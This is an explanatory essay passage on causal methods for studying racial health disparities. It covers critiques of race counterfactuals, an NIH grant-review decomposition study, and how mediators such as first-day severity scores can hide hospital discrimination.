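Some health researchers use race as a stand-in for exposure to racism and ask how Black people's health would change if they were White. Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) object in *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* that this treats White people as unaffected by racism, when they benefit from it. For example, past housing and welfare programmes that excluded Black Americans made White recipients wealthier. A comparison with White people therefore doesn't show what would happen if racism didn't exist.

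Suppose that a minority and a majority group would both have a death rate of 10% without racism, and that racism raises the minority's rate to 12% and lowers the majority's to 9%. If the groups are otherwise alike, the total causal effect of race is 3 percentage points. But ending racism would lower the minority's death rate by only 2 points, because the other point is an advantage that the majority would lose.

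Bell and colleagues prefer to ask, as VanderWeele and Robinson do, how Black people would fare under White people's living conditions. They say such methods don't directly rely on counterfactual thinking, but a death rate under conditions that never existed is a counterfactual. Bell and colleagues also consider the approach incomplete, because White people may gain more from the same income or education.

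They recommend studying each racial group separately, or comparing people within one group, such as Black immigrants and Black people born in the United States. Such studies can identify what harms Black people's health without making White people's health the standard. But immigrants may be healthier for reasons unrelated to racism, and research on Black patients alone can't show whether a hospital treats Black and White patients differently.

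### When the outcome is a decision

A study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, shows what changes when people decide the outcome. Reviewers give each proposal a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and a panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half. Only proposals that are discussed can normally be funded.

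*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) analysed proposals for NIH's main type of grant from 2014 to 2016. Among lead applicants who had given full demographic information, the data include every proposal from Black applicants and a sample of those from White applicants. Panels discussed 56.4% of the White applicants' proposals and 43.9% of the Black applicants'. The paper reports a disparity (White minus Black) of 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval given as 11.3 to 16.3 in one place and 8 to 16 in another. The wider interval fits the uncertainty in the two rates better.

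Their causal graph resembles the standard fairness model:

| Role | Variables |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Race of the lead applicant |
| Associated with race | Gender and ethnicity |
| Mediators | Preliminary score |
| | New or renewed proposal, and whether it was a resubmission |
| | Degree, career stage and the institution's level of funding |
| | Review group and the part of the NIH handling the proposal |
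| Outcome | Whether the panel discussed the proposal |

Prakash and colleagues ask how much of the disparity would remain if Black applicants had the same distribution of some other variable as White applicants. They don't estimate an effect of race. To equalise scores, for instance, they replace each Black applicant's score with one drawn at random from White applicants of the same gender and ethnicity in the same part of the review system. They also keep each panel's share of discussed proposals fixed, because moving one proposal into discussion usually moves another out.

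Equalising the scores left a disparity of 0.1 points (interval −2.7 to 2.9). Equalising any other group of variables barely reduced the original disparity. For example, Black applicants were more often at an early stage of their careers, but giving them the same mix of degrees, career stages and institutions as White applicants would have made little difference.

The result is partly built into the process, since panels use the scores to decide which proposals to skip. But any panel member can rescue a low-scoring proposal, so panels could have rescued more from White applicants. The analysis finds no sign that they did so to any great extent. This is close to a finding about discrimination, because the outcome is the panels' choice and the data include the scores, which were the main basis for it. No intensive care dataset comes as close to recording everything that determines whether a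 patient dies.

But it rules out bias only in the last step. The scores are also decisions, made by reviewers who could see each applicant's name, institution and publications. If the reviewers were biased, their bias would affect the scores, and the disparity left after equalising the scores would still be close to zero.

Prakash and colleagues describe two experiments on the reviewers, with conflicting results. In one, researchers removed the applicants' identities from 1,200 proposals, and the gap in average scores between Black and White applicants halved. In the other, researchers changed the names on 48 proposals to suggest a different race, and the scores hardly changed.

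Leavitt's distinction may help reconcile the two. Swapping a name changes only the applicant's apparent race, so it measures an all-else-equal effect. Hiding an applicant's identity may also hide a famous institution or a strong reputation, which White applicants have more often, so reviewers could be responding to prestige rather than race. Whether that is unfair depends on whether prestige is a legitimate reason to favour a proposal, and on how applicants gained it.

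The NIH has tried to reduce the influence of reputation. Since January 2025, reviewers have judged the applicant's expertise and resources as adequate or not, instead of scoring them from 1 to 9. Prakash and colleagues simulated this change by converting the old scores for the investigator and the research environment into pass or fail at various cut-offs. At realistic cut-offs, the disparity hardly changed. They had no data from the new system, and reviewers may behave differently under it.

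The main estimate also assumes no unmeasured confounding between scores and discussion, so it could be wrong if panels noticed strengths in a proposal that its score didn't reflect. The data lack applicants' publication records and professional networks, which might help explain why the scores differed. Explaining that difference is now the more important problem.

### A zero direct effect does not clear a hospital

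Unfair treatment can pass through a mediator in medicine too. If family doctors refer minority patients late, the resulting deaths will appear in the indirect effect.

The hospital may also cause some of the indirect effect. Suppose all patients arrive with the same infection. Staff give antibiotics promptly to 80% of majority patients but only 50% of minority patients. Within a day, 20% of those treated promptly and 60% of those treated late are severely ill. The risk of death is 30% for the severely ill and 10% for everyone else, whatever their race.

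| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Treated promptly | 80% | 50% |
| Severely ill after a day | 28% | 40% |
| Death rate | 15.6% | 18% |

If the analyst measures severity after the first day and uses it as the mediator, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect (majority minus minority) is −2.4 points. All the extra deaths result from the hospital's delay, yet the analysis seems to show that minority patients were simply sicker. This is a practical risk, because the Australian intensive care study used a severity score based on test results from the first 24 hours. Measuring severity on arrival would avoid this problem.

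A direct effect near zero can also be the sum of two larger, opposite effects. For example, selection may make minority patients look more likely to survive, while worse treatment by staff lowers their chance of survival.

The law also doesn't always require a direct effect on the outcome. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann noted in 2020, US employment law forbids using race or sex as a "motivating factor" even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer who counts a woman's sex against her may break the law even if they would have rejected her anyway.

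It is therefore a mistake to treat a direct effect as the only real proof of discrimination. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a report on American policing that acknowledged abundant research on racial disparities but said there was often little useful data on whether race influenced policing "in a causal sense". A health authority that reasoned this way could overlook late referrals for years while waiting for evidence about the final stage of care.

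### What further evidence would help?

To find discrimination in a hospital, researchers need to study what staff do. They can replace death as the outcome with a decision, such as whether a doctor orders a blood test, calls a specialist or offers dialysis. Chang and colleagues did this when they compared how often similar Black and White patients received laboratory tests. Missing variables could still explain a direct effect on such a decision, but biology can explain it only by changing what patients need.

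Audit experiments use random assignment to deal with missing variables. Researchers give clinicians invented patients, each randomly labeled with a race or sex, and compare the diagnoses or treatments the clinicians choose. Because the labels are random, any consistent difference must come from how clinicians respond to them. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that some researchers regard assigning the label as a well-defined manipulation, which meets Holland's objection.

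Such an experiment still covers only one decision, and clinicians may be more careful with a written case than on a crowded ward. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by hiding race from people making real decisions. Gaebler and colleagues cite a trial that masked race in the police reports prosecutors used to decide whether to bring charges. Hospitals could try the same with committees that work from paperwork, such as those that choose patients for a transplant list. Researchers could also follow Leavitt and vary insurance or neighbourhood along with race, to learn whether doctors respond to race itself or to circumstances that often accompany it.

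In chart review, clinicians who don't know a patient's race read the notes from past cases and judge whether the care was prompt and appropriate. This can uncover delays that a severity score would hide, including the late antibiotics in the example. Its weakness is that the staff being judged also wrote the notes. If they recorded one group's pain less fully, a reviewer might agree that those patients needed less treatment.

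Researchers would then have to work out how much of the disparity in deaths the unequal care explains. Suppose a review finds that minority patients are 10 percentage points less likely to receive a drug they need, and trials show that the drug lowers the risk of death by 5 points. Unequal prescribing would then add half a point to minority patients' death rate. If the direct effect raised that rate by 2 points, the other 1.5 would need a different explanation. In the intensive care records, where the direct effect favours minority patients, the same gap in prescribing could exist without the decomposition showing it.
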